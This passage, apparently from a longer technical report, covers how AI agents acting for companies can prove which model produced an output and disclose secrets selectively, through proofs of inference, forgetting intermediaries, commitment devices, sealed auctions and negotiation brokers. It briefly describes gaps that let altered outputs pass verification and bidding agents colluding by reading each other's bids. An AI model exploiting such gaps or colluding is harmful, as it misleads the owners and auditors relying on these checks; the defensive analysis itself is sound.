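The figures for zkLLM come from Xia and colleagues. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, which took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times ordinary use and the time to check a proof as about 17 seconds. FlashProve can handle such a large model partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

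Speed per token can be misleading for an agent that has to wait for an answer. Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches its speed of 110 tokens a second by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together. Such a batch takes nearly four minutes, which is fast enough for a contract negotiation but much too slow for a trading agent.

An owner can reduce the computing spent on proofs by proving only some decisions. If an agent commits to all its outputs and an auditor then picks 1% of them at random for proof, an overhead of 72 times the ordinary computing falls to an average of 0.72 times. Suppose cheating gains g when the output isn't checked and brings a penalty F when it is. Cheating then loses on average if 0.01F is more than 0.99g, so the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain.

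Even a valid proof may not cover everything a reader cares about. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists FlashProve's limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, it hides the weights but not the network's design, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices, so it applies to what the agent did only if the owner runs that version. Switching to that version can change the agent's behaviour. In Solberg's tests, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same first choice for the next word as the original in 86.3% of positions.

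Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights completely. An agent that proved one decision a minute would reach that number in two weeks, so Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the computation as the model actually runs, without a whole-number version of the model. The default settings let an owner replace almost half the words in a reply without detection. Song accepts this because the aim is to catch owners who save money by running a cheaper model. These settings wouldn't be good enough for an agent whose decision is a single word, such as "accept". Lowering the limit on undetected changes from 50% to 10% of the words takes about 6.6 times as much proving, and a single changed word could still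 go undetected.

These proofs connect an output to a particular set of weights. They don't show that a model is honest or what it will do next, so someone still has to test the model with those weights first.

### Intermediaries that inspect and then forget

A reader may need to see something only long enough to make a decision. Suppose a design is equally likely to be worth 50 to a buyer or nothing, and the seller of a good design won't take less than 30. A buyer that can't inspect the design will pay at most 25, so good designs don't sell. But a buyer that inspects the design first can copy it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

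*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit to forgetting. The buyer sends a copy of its agent into secure hardware, where the copy inspects the design. If the copy decides to buy at 40, the buyer gets the design and both sides gain 10. Otherwise the hardware deletes the copy and everything it saw. Attestation lets the seller check in advance that the program will carry out this deletion. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) also favours secure hardware for this purpose, because zero-knowledge proofs and computing on encrypted data either cost the buyer more or leak valuable partial information.

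An intermediary of this kind is only as trustworthy as the hardware it runs on, which has the weaknesses described above. Its answers also reveal information. If it tells a buyer whether the seller would accept a given price, the buyer can find the seller's exact minimum, a whole number from 1 to 100, with seven questions. The intermediary should therefore answer once and then shut down, or limit the total number of questions from all the copies that a buyer sends.

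### Disclosure to agents that have committed themselves

An agent may be willing to reveal a secret if the other side can't use it against the agent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first doesn't know how strong the second is, and an inspection to find out would also reveal a weak point in the second's defences.

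Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.2. The second country wins 80% of wars if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so war is worth 0.6 to it if strong and 0.2 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 25% chance that the second is strong. If it offers 0.6 of the territory, the second country always accepts and the first keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights. The first country then has a 75% chance of getting 0.8 and a 25% chance of getting nothing, for an average of 0.6. This is more than 0.4, so it makes the low offer, which leads to war if the second country is strong.

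A strong country could avoid the war by allowing an inspection. But if an attack on the weak point would lower its payoff by 0.3, the inspection would leave it with 0.3 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, so it refuses. If the strong country can instead open its records only to a program that must offer a strong rival 0.7 and leave the weak point alone, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.3 instead of nothing.

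DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind. Each player submits a device that reads the other's device before it reveals or does anything. The device discloses its owner's private information only if the other device is the agreed one. If so, it plays its part in the agreed outcome, and otherwise it punishes the other player. Players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each expects at least

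max_a E[u(a, τ)]

Here τ is the harshest punishment the others can impose, a is the punished player's reply, and E averages over what that player doesn't know. The punishers therefore have to keep their private information from the player they punish. This set includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each player must be able to confirm that the device it reads controls the other player. Disclosures must be true, so that a weak country can't pass itself off as strong. The players must be able to bind themselves to both the deal and the punishment, and they must start from the same estimates of each other's private information. They must also share a source of random numbers that produces its result only after they submit their devices.

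Like CliqueBot, the devices in the theorem cooperate only with exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that simulates the other program and has a small chance ε of cooperating outright, similar to Oesterheld's design. A player can gain at most U((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by switching to another program, where U is the highest payoff in the game. If U is 1, this limit is about 0.11 when ε is 0.05 and about 0.02 when ε is 0.01.

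A program's code may contain the secret it is supposed to protect, so letting another agent read the code could reveal it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the rules for disclosure in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it shouldn't. They say neither institutions nor AI systems had the necessary abilities at the time of writing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that separately built agents may not be able to read each other's commitments.

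The assumption that disclosures are true is more reasonable for some secrets than for others. An inspector can count a supplier's stock, but a price limit is harder to check because the owner can write a false one into the agent's files. Attestation would show only that the file contains that number.

### Rival bidders

Two companies' agents bid for a machine in a sealed auction, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each company's value for the machine is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each agent bids half its company's value. If the rival does this, its bids are spread evenly from 0 to 50, so an agent whose company values the machine at v and that bids b earns (v − b) × b/50 on average, which is highest when b is v/2.

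If an agent's company values the machine at 80, the agent bids 40, wins 80% of the time and makes an average profit of 32. A rival that can read that bid will bid slightly more than 40 whenever its own value is above 40. The agent then wins only 40% of the time, and its average profit falls to 16.

The bidders should therefore reveal nothing to each other about their values or bids, including any data from which a reader could work them out. The rule "bid half the value" can be public, because a rival that knows it still does best to follow the same rule. The auctioneer needs each bid and proof that the bidder can pay, but should not be able to open the bids until the auction closes. The bidders should ask for attestation that the auction program deletes losing bids, since an auctioneer who kept them could use them to set minimum prices in later sales. The designer should refuse to let the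 bidders read each other even if both ask, because they could use that access to take turns winning at a low price.

A leak would show up as unusually narrow losses. When the agent with a value of 80 loses a fair auction, the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 50, so only about one loss in ten is by less than 1. If most losses are that narrow, the rival is probably reading the bids. Collusion would instead lower the winning bid. It should average about 33 in this auction, so a much lower average over many sales would be a reason to investigate.

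### Partners on a joint task

Suppose one company's agent designs a cooling plate and another company supplies the metal. Both companies want a plate that works, so their agents should share plans, deadlines, test results and any change that affects the other's work. Each agent should be able to read the other's notes but write only to its own. A protocol like Agent2Agent, which passes tasks and results without exposing either agent's memory, is a reasonable starting point.

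The supplier may still want to keep the metal's exact properties secret. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a supplier allows a computation with its data but forbids exporting the data. The system runs the computation in a protected environment and releases only selected results, such as the highest temperature.

Those results can reveal the secret too. In a simple plate, the temperature difference between the two sides is qL/k, where q is the heat flow per square metre, L is the thickness and k is the metal's conductivity. With q = 100,000 and a plate 0.01 metres thick, an exact answer of 5 degrees reveals that k is 200. Rounding to the nearest 5 degrees hides more, because k could then be anything from about 133 to 400. But the designer can ask about a plate ten times as thick, for which the rounded answer is 50 degrees and k must be between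 about 190 and 211.

The supplier should therefore give only a pass or fail against the temperature limit, and only for designs the partners might really build. It can show the full data to an independent tester who has no use for it. If the partners share too little, they will duplicate work or make parts that don't fit. If the supplier reveals too much, it may receive long runs of odd test designs, or a competitor may soon offer a metal with the same properties.

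### Negotiators whose interests partly overlap

A supplier will accept any price above 60 for an order, and the customer will pay up to 100. Fast delivery would cost the supplier 5 and is worth 15 to the customer. Both want to find this extra 10, but they disagree about how to divide the gains.

The customer and supplier should tell each other which terms matter most to them, and show that their agents have authority to sign and won't go back on an agreed term. They should keep their price limits private. If the supplier's limit leaks, the customer can offer 61 and refuse to go higher. But if both limits stay hidden, each side may hold out for too much and lose a deal that would be worth a combined 40 to them even without fast delivery.

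An intermediary that keeps no record of what it is told can reduce this risk. Each agent gives it a limit, and it announces either a price that both accept or that no deal is possible. Suppose the supplier's limit is 60 and the customer's is 100. If the intermediary always chose the price halfway between the limits, it would announce 80, and the customer could work out the supplier's limit and use it in the next negotiation. If the intermediary instead picks a price at random between the limits and gets 80, the customer learns only that the supplier's limit is no higher than 80.

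The supplier could also enter a false limit. With the halfway rule, claiming 70 would raise the price to 85, but the supplier would lose the deal if the customer's true limit turned out to be 65. If false limits become common, the intermediary will miss many possible deals, and the two sides may do better with an intermediary that can check costs against invoices.

A supplier whose limit has leaked will see its final prices move with that limit. It can test for this by giving its agent a different limit in some randomly chosen negotiations while keeping the agent's opening offers the same. If the customer's first reply changes with the hidden limit, the limit has leaked. If the supplier has revealed too little, negotiations will fail when a deal was possible. An independent reviewer who sees both limits after a failed negotiation can count how often this happens without telling either side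 the other's limit.
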